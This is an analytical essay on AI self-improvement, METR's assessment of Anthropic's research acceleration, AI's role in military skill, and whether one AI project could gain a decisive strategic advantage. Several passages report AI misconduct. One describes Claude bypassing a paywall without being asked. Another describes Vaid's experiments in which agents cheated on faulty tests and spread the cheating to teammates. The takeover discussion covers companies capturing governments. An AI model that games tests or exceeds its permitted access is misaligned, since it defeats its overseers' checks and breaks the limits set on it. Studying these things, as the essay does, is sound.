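Using its own AI spares a company from waiting for other organisations, but some parts of its research still take time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of which people spend checking the results. AI then does everything else a hundred times faster, so the other 90 days of work take less than one. The project now takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster. If the AI were infinitely fast, the project would still take ten days. In general, if AI speeds up all but a share s of the work by a factor of k,

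total speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

and this can never exceed 1/s. If a tenth of the work can't go faster, the ceiling is tenfold. Checking took up a tenth of the original project and takes up more than nine tenths of the new one, so a task that hardly seemed to matter before automation can determine the pace afterwards.

Even a tenfold ceiling allows a decade of progress in a year, which no ministry or court could match. The ceiling can also rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI might improve. If AI needs less computing power to run, a company gets more AI work out of the same computers but still waits for people to do whatever AI can't. If AI becomes more capable, fewer tasks require people. In the example, cutting the human share from a tenth to a twentieth would raise the ceiling from tenfold to twentyfold. A company could also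 reduce the human share by having people check less of the work. A laboratory can often decide to do this alone, whereas a hospital would have to discuss it with regulators and insurers.

Computing power is harder to do without, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. Suppose AI gives a company ten times as much research labour but no more computing power. Progress doesn't speed up at all if every idea needs its own large experiment, but most of the gain might survive if researchers can find substitutes for experiments.

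Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily a company can replace one with the other. In their main model, the two are strong substitutes, so AI research could accelerate without more computers. Their other model allows for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI systems. In that model the elasticity is close to zero, so more labour achieves little without more computing power. It isn't clear from the data which model is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

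Better software could ease this bottleneck by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers could run more experiments. That works if researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. If they must test ideas at full scale, and full scale keeps growing, the savings disappear.

Training may impose a similar limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past improvements in software have helped large models much more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme version in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by either software or computing power, whichever is smaller. If computing power is 10 and software improves from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. Further software improvements then add nothing until the company gets more computing power. They also suggest a less pessimistic reading,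 in which researchers found methods suited to large models simply because companies were building larger and larger ones, and might find others if computing power stopped growing.

Some skills, such as driving, also depend on data from real use, which faster programmers can't supply. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to AI in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most progress in AI methods is really progress in data, and a study whose results suggest that data won't be a bottleneck.

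AI research may therefore speed up unevenly. AI is already good at problems with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, but some of these leave little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of what its hardware can deliver, AI can make it at most twice as fast on that hardware. Progress might surge while AI works through these problems, then slow down when the remaining ones require judgement about what to build next. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes much better at AI research, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while its broader usefulness grows more slowly.

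Outsiders can still slow the loop by controlling the money and the sites for computers. Customers and investors pay for the chips, so if progress needs more computing power, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy could hold back research inside the company. This connection is currently weaker because investors provide most of the money and can pay for computers before customers do. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition.

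### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The most direct evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models and the risks they pose. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

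The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. The public version of METR's report centres on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.9 times from that index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

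METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which one would need to judge how long the acceleration can last. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities.

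Two years of progress in one year is a discontinuity of one year by AI Impacts' measure, far below the ten years it counts as substantial. If progress is measured yearly, even a sudden tenfold speed-up would be a discontinuity of only nine years. A self-improving AI could therefore leave most institutions far behind without producing a substantial discontinuity by this measure.

### From faster staff to faster progress

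Reports of how much AI helps individual employees give much larger numbers than estimates of overall progress.

| What sped up | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Technical workers, early 2026 survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 survey | About 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, informal reports, late 2026 | About 12 times |
| Anthropic's overall progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
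| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how a large increase in productivity can produce a modest increase in progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on both software and the computing power used for training. If the two have contributed equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because it is unclear how much of the speed-up AI caused.

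Software in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the company has no extra computing power for experiments, labour has to increase by the square of the increase in software progress, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI must help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that by now AI would have to make researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day outside, which a company couldn't achieve just by hiring.

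Ten is close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff report, but I wouldn't put much weight on the match. When Anthropic used a staff survey in a risk report earlier in the year, METR (2026) objected that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people answering similar surveys had misjudged their own productivity.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that computing power for experiments kept growing as before. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more computing power so that they could test their extra ideas. He uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

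software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, computing power accounts for 45 percent of the acceleration. That would reduce AI's share from METR's 80 percent to about 44 percent, and Tadepalli puts it below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training, because experiments use separate computing power. It also matters for the damping argument, because the more the acceleration depends on buying computers, the more the outside world can slow it down.

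People also remain in charge of the research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes systems that try to improve the research process itself. Earlier systems showed promise in coding, but it was unclear how well they could make frontier AI research more efficient.

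A company might double its pace once, when it first gives its researchers good AI tools, and then stay at the new pace for years. Showing that AI progress is feeding on itself would require evidence that the speed-up keeps growing even when computing power and staff numbers don't. METR's public figures cover too short a period to show this.

The companies' warning thresholds suggest they take the possibility seriously. Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Progress meets it if it is twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in the autumn of 2026 that it might be about to reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already had by then. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the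 company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Forecasts after the METR assessment

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, reacted more strongly than most. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had changed little. Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario.

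Even with its most aggressive settings, their own forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year.

The project used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, and now expects one at some point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The project also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

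| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the project's own model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-times speed-up in November | February 2027 |

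The last date moves later if AI was providing only a 1.2-times speed-up in May, because growth is slower in the model runs that fit both figures.

These dates are less independent than they look. Most rely on data from one company, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced them more than any other source. They published quickly and couldn't work out why their earlier model had been wrong. If Tadepalli is right about computing power, the 1.7 figure is too high and the forecasts that depend on it are too early. Still, the earlier forecasts predicted too little acceleration, so it is hard to dismiss the new ones as the usual enthusiasm.

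### Limits outside the AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so they don't expect self-improvement to make a fast takeoff plausible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that this would remain true even if AI improved itself. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the usual slow spread of technology.

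This is a good argument about many of AI's effects. An AI that made itself a hundred times better at designing drugs would still need patients for its trials, and a better legal program still wouldn't be allowed to act as a judge. If the acceleration is narrow, which Cunningham and colleagues think is more likely in the near term, there would be even more work outside the laboratory that the new systems couldn't do well.

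But the argument is about impact, and self-improvement affects how much capability society has to deal with. In the earlier example, the best machine jumped from 1 unit to 10, and twenty years of gradual adoption limited the largest yearly gain to five years' worth of progress at the old rate. If self-improvement had taken the machine to 100 units and adoption had been just as gradual, the largest yearly gain would have been 54 years' worth.

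A company that uses an AI internally has already deployed it, and may do so months before anyone outside can examine it. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when one includes models the company had not publicly released. Internal use can also have effects outside the company. Bot Mutiny describes an internal statistics project at Anthropic in which Claude, without being asked, bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia. By Anthropic's account, Claude did not access any individual voter's records. The incident was minor, but no hospital, bank or ministry had to adopt the AI for it to happen.

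Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments can also limit AI companies by inspecting internal systems, requiring human review, or restricting computing power for research, which Tadepalli's analysis favours. These limits would be external to the AI and would constrain its capabilities before they affected society. But this answer is in tension with their guide's advice to worry less about how fast capabilities develop and to concentrate on deployment. A government that followed that advice would regulate hospitals and banks while the acceleration took place inside the AI companies.

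## When AI supplies the skill as well as the weapons

Self-improving AI removes much of the delay between building a technology and using it. The comparison with war can also fail because Biddle treats skill as separate from equipment and slow to build. If AI can supply some of that skill, part of force employment becomes software, which an army can copy to every unit overnight.

Biddle doesn't consider this possibility in *Military Power*. Extending his theory to it is an inference, and how far that inference holds depends on which parts of an army's skill AI can supply.

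### From drill to learning in combat

Individual drill is the easiest part to copy, at least for pilots, because a new autonomous aircraft flies as well as the last one from the day it leaves the factory. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes the US Air Force's plan to field thousands of relatively cheap autonomous aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. According to Gross's *Comment on Scharre*, developers in Ukraine have worked on drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to the target if the pilot loses contact.

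AI has less to offer in physical drill, because people still have to dig positions, camouflage vehicles and repair generators. Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out that even staff officers work long hours under strain and go out to inspect and correct problems in person.

Small-unit initiative is harder for AI to supply, because a squad leader has to decide with whatever information is at hand. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises American forces to assume they will fight most future operations with poor communications or none. A powerful AI in a distant data centre would then be no help, and models small enough to run on a drone perform noticeably worse.

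AI could remove one political obstacle, though. A dictator who fears independent-minded junior officers has less reason to fear a drone that chooses its own route around a hill, so an authoritarian army might let its machines make decisions that its lieutenants aren't allowed to make. It would still need rules about when a machine may open fire, and soldiers who trust the machines enough to advance behind them. Daniels treats that trust as a separate problem from acquiring the technology.

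Much of combined-arms coordination is timing, which suits computers. Gross distinguishes between AI that handles routine tasks for skilled people and AI that does what people could not, such as directing huge numbers of expendable craft at once. The second kind would change war more, but it needs sensors, computers, weapons and procedures that work together, and American attempts to build such systems have failed because they were too complex. Coordination also requires authority. A program can calculate when the artillery should stop firing and the infantry should move, but the timetable is little use if the two answer to different commanders who don't accept it.

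The best current evidence concerns staff planning. In 2025 the US Air Force ran short experiments, called DASH, comparing software with human planners. In the second, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The Department of War (the Pentagon) said these solutions were about as accurate as those produced by people. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans would not have worked, and quoted a general who expected to need people to check them for the foreseeable future.

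In one case, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. This is a small example of why skill might start to change quickly when AI supplies it. An army has to retrain each human planner to correct a common mistake, but it can correct every copy of a program with one change.

The third experiment, at Nellis Air Force Base, produced a larger gap. The base reports that AI systems took under a minute to draw up plans that accounted for fuel, time, risk, routes and the mix of forces. The best system's plans were 97 percent viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

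Richards and Arrington (2026) add in *The Machine Staff* that the company behind the best system had cleaned the data and translated the written material before the software received the problem. In a real headquarters, that preparation is a large part of the job. The comparison is also between the best program and typical human performance, and one of the operators called the program's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners would have to finish. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that planning algorithms had made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

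The US military is already using such tools outside experiments. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, but leaves the choice of targets to people. Richards and Arrington would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while keeping most of the people who coordinate that work and are accountable for it. A smaller staff is easier to hide and move. It may also cope badly if the network fails or a section chief dies during a crisis, because a headquarters relies partly on spare people to keep working.

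People could keep the final decision and still lose some control over it. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* observes that AI filters the information and options that reach a commander. An analysis in War on the Rocks says that a neat AI plan can hide choices that nobody has made, such as which of two objectives matters more. It suggests having AI produce several versions of a campaign and having planners look for where each one fails.

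Copying could matter most for learning from combat, but there is least evidence about it there. The armies of the First World War took almost four years to work out how to attack under modern firepower. An AI that studied every engagement could, in principle, send revised tactics to every drone by the next morning. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre calls the extreme case a "singularity" in warfare, in which AI changes tactics so much that people can't keep up.

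Lindsay takes a reason for doubt from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only after people repair it in the field. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships, and soldiers' trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on the walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

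An AI that could repair its own software during a battle would partly answer Parnas's objection. It would still need accurate reports of what had happened, which the enemy would try to falsify. Copying one program to every drone also copies its mistakes, so a decoy that fools one drone will probably fool them all until the next update.

### When thinking is no longer the limit

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (January 2026), Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, assumed that AI would remove human intelligence as a constraint on war. They considered what would then decide the contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and cyber attack and defence.

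ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes their main example of quantity against quality. One air force has 300 superb autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft. The other has 950 cheaper ones. Under Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength is the quality of its aircraft multiplied by the square of their number:

| Force | Quality | Aircraft | Strength |
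|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 9 | 300 | 9 × 300² = 810,000 |
| Cheap | 1 | 950 | 1 × 950² = 902,500 |

Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to deal with. The cheap force wins with about 304 aircraft left, which is the square root of the difference between the two scores. It loses about 646 aircraft to destroy 300, or roughly two for one. The expensive aircraft would destroy nine for each one they lost only if the two sides met in equal numbers.

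The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly a ninefold advantage in quality over the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled it, since three squared is nine. The RAND analysts think nine is probably about the largest quality advantage anyone could have over a sophisticated opponent.

One aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for such a ceiling, and the result depends on that ceiling. If the expensive fighters had a quality of 11, their score would be 990,000 and they would win. The square law also assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft. If they fought one-on-one, numbers would not be squared, and the expensive force would win by 2,700 to 950. Given Biddle's doubts about Lanchester's equations, the example is better treated as an illustration that numbers can outweigh quality than as a forecast.

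The cheap force is about 3.2 times as large, so it costs less overall only if each of its aircraft costs less than a third as much. According to ScienceBlog, China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 of the robotic fighters would cost as much as about 200 J-20s. But the 300 fighters in the example are also uncrewed. Without a cockpit, ejection seat and life support, they might be cheaper than J-20s too, which would narrow the cost gap.

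AI matters in this example mainly because it removes the need for 950 trained pilots. The air force could store the aircraft for years, like missiles, and test them occasionally. Better tactics would still help. An update that made each cheap aircraft 20 percent more effective would be worth as much as about 90 more aircraft. But a rival might match the update within weeks, whereas it would need factories to match the additional aircraft. Once both sides can copy skill, they are limited by production and mass.

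The RAND analysts expect AI to help the side that hides more than the side that tries to find it. They describe "fog of war machines", an idea proposed in a 2019 War on the Rocks article, that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. They argue that finding is difficult because combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case in a reasonable time. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems. The analysts' better argument is that a finder can't analyse information it doesn't have, however intelligent it is.

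The analysts expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them. They don't expect a single AI general or swarms that decide everything for themselves, because forward units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and this would remain true however clever both became.

Cyber attackers currently have an advantage because they need to find only one weakness, while defenders must protect everything. The RAND analysts think AI could help defenders more than attackers by writing software with fewer weaknesses. The AI itself would then become a target, because an attacker who took over the AI guarding a network could gain access to the whole network.

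The study assumes unlimited machine intelligence, yet its conclusion is largely about organisation. The analysts think the advantage may go to the side that manages the transition best. For the United States, that would mean accepting the loss of many cheap aircraft and taking deception seriously. The barriers that Steckler found in today's forces would hinder both. An army could have excellent AI tacticians and still give them only a small fleet of expensive aircraft that it is afraid to lose.

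### Does AI make human judgment more valuable?

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reach almost the opposite conclusion about skill. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a vehicle in a photograph is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to the family next door. They argue that AI makes judgment more valuable by making prediction cheaper, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

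How much an army can automate then depends on the quality of its data and the difficulty of the judgment.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines do well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon mistakes its target |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

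If commanders can say in advance exactly what to do in each situation, one decision at the top can govern thousands of machines. Otherwise, people throughout the army have to make more decisions, because each new prediction requires another judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay think commanders usually can't specify this much in advance in war, and expect even junior soldiers to need political sense and enough technical skill to reprogram systems when something unexpected happens.

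Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect opponents to adapt by changing the problem. An enemy who can't beat an AI at finding tanks may stop using tanks, poison the data, or provoke a moral controversy that divides an alliance. Wars could become longer and less decisive as a result. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they developed the argument for an academic audience and again concluded that AI would make people more important in war.

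This account fits the DASH experiments well. People prepared the data, the software produced the plans, and people had to finish them. The war with Iran fits too, since much faster targeting did not bring strategic success. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the war as another failure of strategic air power, despite AI's help.

It is less clear that the argument holds for AI agents, which can pursue a goal through many steps, use tools and revise their plans. If the same system supplies both prediction and judgment, making one of them easier to produce need not make people more valuable.

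Lindsay's 2023 article shows which parts of the argument are out of date. He reviewed eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning and argued that war rarely meets them. One was that the task should not require long chains of reasoning or broad background knowledge. AI systems have since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, so they can manage long chains of reasoning, at least where the result can be checked. Lindsay also called artificial general intelligence "still just science fiction" and described all the AI then attracting attention as automated prediction.

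Other conditions have held up better. Machine learning works best when it has many past examples and its subject changes slowly, but wars are rare and enemies adapt deliberately. Lindsay gives the example of a drone swarm that could easily defeat a present-day company of soldiers. He argues that by the time anyone has such a swarm, the company will probably have changed too.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also use "judgment" for two different abilities. One is noticing that the data are unreliable or that a plan no longer fits the situation. Nothing in their argument shows that software can't acquire this skill. The other is deciding what a war is for and how much harm is acceptable. An AI could answer those questions too, but a government may have good reasons to reserve the decision for people who can be held responsible. Human judgment is then necessary because people insist on it, not because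 machines are incapable. A government that cared less about responsibility, or feared losing, could hand over much more to AI.

### AI agents have organisations too

If an army replaced part of its staff with AI agents, the agents would have to work together and could pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six AI models and 20,111 agents. The experiments involved programming, not war, but they provide unusually direct evidence of how a group of agents can fail even when its members mostly behave well alone.

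Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that it couldn't complete the task. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

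In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic system marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7 percent |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33 percent |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4 percent |
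| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94 percent |
| With an accepted cheat that an audit had reversed | 68 percent |
| After an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34 percent |

A sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, explains most of the cheating in the first round. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence. Both groups' instructions included the rule against cheating, but many agents seem to have given more weight to what the system would accept.

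Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Agents could see the work of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

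Warnings helped if they came early. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut the number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is a modest example of recognising that a measure no longer serves its purpose, a skill that Goldfarb and Lindsay assign to people. Cheating also didn't always carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, all 3,055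 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Programming problems with a planted cheater are weak evidence of how a military staff would behave. But armies have a similar weakness, since the US Army promoted officers who reported success with its failing Shadow drones. A team of AI planning agents might likewise learn to satisfy the software that scores its plans, and could do so in a few rounds rather than a decade.

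Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that honest agents' warnings arrive first. Both are rules about how a group works, so AI could supply much of an army's tactical skill without removing the need for good organisation. An army that copied a capable model could still get poor results if it organised the copies badly.

### If both sides have the same skill

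Biddle expects new weapons to make much less difference when both armies have mastered the modern system. If AI gave everyone that mastery, weak armies would stop suffering the lopsided defeats that he attributes to poor skill. Battles would be hard-fought and depend more on numbers, as in the RAND example. Fast-spreading skill would then make war less prone to sudden changes.

But an army that acquired only the software might not become an equal. At 73 Easting, an automatic alarm could have given the Iraqi crews the warning they lacked, but it couldn't have dug their tanks into the ground. In Biddle's simulations, a warning alone made almost no difference. For the same reason, partial skill from AI could be nearly worthless until soldiers or machines supplied the rest, and then suddenly very valuable.

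Equality in skill might also be brief. The armies in Biddle's cases changed their methods over years, so two skilled opponents could stay roughly matched throughout a war. If their tactics came from software, the balance between them could shift with each update. The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that American superiority could erode during a long war if opponents develop countermeasures faster.

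Even lasting equality would restore Biddle's result only if soldiers and vehicles could still hide. The RAND analysts expect AI-directed deception to let them do so. If AI instead made everything on the battlefield easy to find, both sides could fight with great skill and still be unable to cross open ground without ruinous losses. That would resemble the Western Front in 1915 more than the battles of 1918.

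## Whether gradual change can still give one side a decisive lead

Two rivals can both improve smoothly while one stays far ahead of the other. AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity compares a technology with its own past, not one owner's technology with another's. Evidence that AI progress is continuous therefore doesn't settle whether a single company or state could become able to overpower the rest.

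A lead that stays the same size can also suddenly become important. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of planning. Some military traps look like good opportunities for the first several moves, so an opponent can avoid them only by thinking further ahead than that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spotting a certain trap takes eight moves of foresight, that each side's AI gains two moves a year, and that one side is a year ahead. When the leader reaches eight moves, its rival is at six. For the next year, the leader can set a trap that its rival can't see, which could decide a war even though the gap is still two moves. The advantage disappears when the rival also reaches eight moves.

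### How far ahead is far enough?

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its owner achieve "complete world domination", whether or not the owner ever uses it. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to be safe from later attacks.

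Many people who expect a continuous takeoff think no one will gain a decisive lead. They argue that dozens of projects will have similar AI, and that the weaker ones can combine against the strongest. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

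Kokotajlo's first premise is that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. He guessed that if the Germany of 1939 had appeared in 1910, it would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the whole world.

The second premise is that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a necessary lead of 30 years shrinks to between three years and about four months. Christiano has similarly likened a 12-month lead in a fast-moving world to having aircraft 30 years early.

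Kokotajlo then argued that an AI company could get such a lead and keep it. Technology companies are often a year ahead of their competitors, and investors will fund an AI company for years without a profit, so it could keep its discoveries to itself instead of selling them. Some would still be stolen or leaked, but spying depends on people and institutions that don't become 10 or 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb.

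He expected coalitions to have trouble catching up, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project with a decisive advantage. He concedes a lot with this second reply, because a coalition of most of the world's governments would be very different from one company in control.

The historical premise is also weaker than it looks. Germany's hypothetical tanks and aircraft in 1910 would soon have needed fuel and parts that hardly anyone was making. A side with a 30-year lead can also destroy an army without gaining lasting control of the country. In 2001 the United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in almost every kind of equipment and drove them from power within months, but they returned to power twenty years later.

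### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo found a more serious problem himself. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas only the leader has, and the time its rivals need to catch up.

Suppose the leader has 200 ideas, its rival has 100, and each doubles its stock every year without sharing any. After three years they have 1,600 and 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the rival is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares them to two cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart even as the distance between them grows.

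In reality most ideas become public, so a company's lead in time shrinks when progress speeds up. If a company's secrets are worth one year of the world's progress and the world starts to move ten times faster, its rivals can match those secrets in about five weeks. By Kokotajlo's reckoning, the lead the company needs also falls, from 30 years to three. It has a thirtieth of the necessary lead both before and after the speed-up, so faster progress alone doesn't bring it closer to a decisive lead.

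To get further ahead, the company must add to its secrets, at a rate that depends on its share of the world's research. The table shows how many years of progress, measured at the old pace, a company would accumulate in three years if nobody else rediscovered its secrets or had any of their own.

| Share of new ideas that the company makes and keeps secret | World progress 10 times faster | World progress 100 times faster |
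|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.3 years | 3 years |
| 10 percent | 3 years | 30 years |
| 30 percent | 9 years | 90 years |

Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically important research when the takeoff began would probably gain a decisive advantage. By this rough calculation, his guess easily holds if progress is 100 times faster than before. If progress is only 10 times faster, the company falls well short of a 30-year lead unless its share of the research grows, which might happen if its secret AI made its own research faster than everyone else's.

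Given this correction, he said his original argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely a takeoff is spread among different projects, the harder it is for any of them to dominate. He still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely than in past periods of rapid change, because secrecy might hold up better than it did when countries tried to guard whole industries.

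He and Christiano also disagreed less than he had thought. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he had doubts about companies. In a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, he noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still produce only a modest fraction of world output. He thought governments would probably seize the project's assets if it became rich enough to threaten them.

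Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could capture one through lobbying, political campaigns and some underhand methods, all improved by AI. Capturing a government takes a much smaller lead than winning a war, and that lead is harder to measure in years of technology.

### What the rival does with its time

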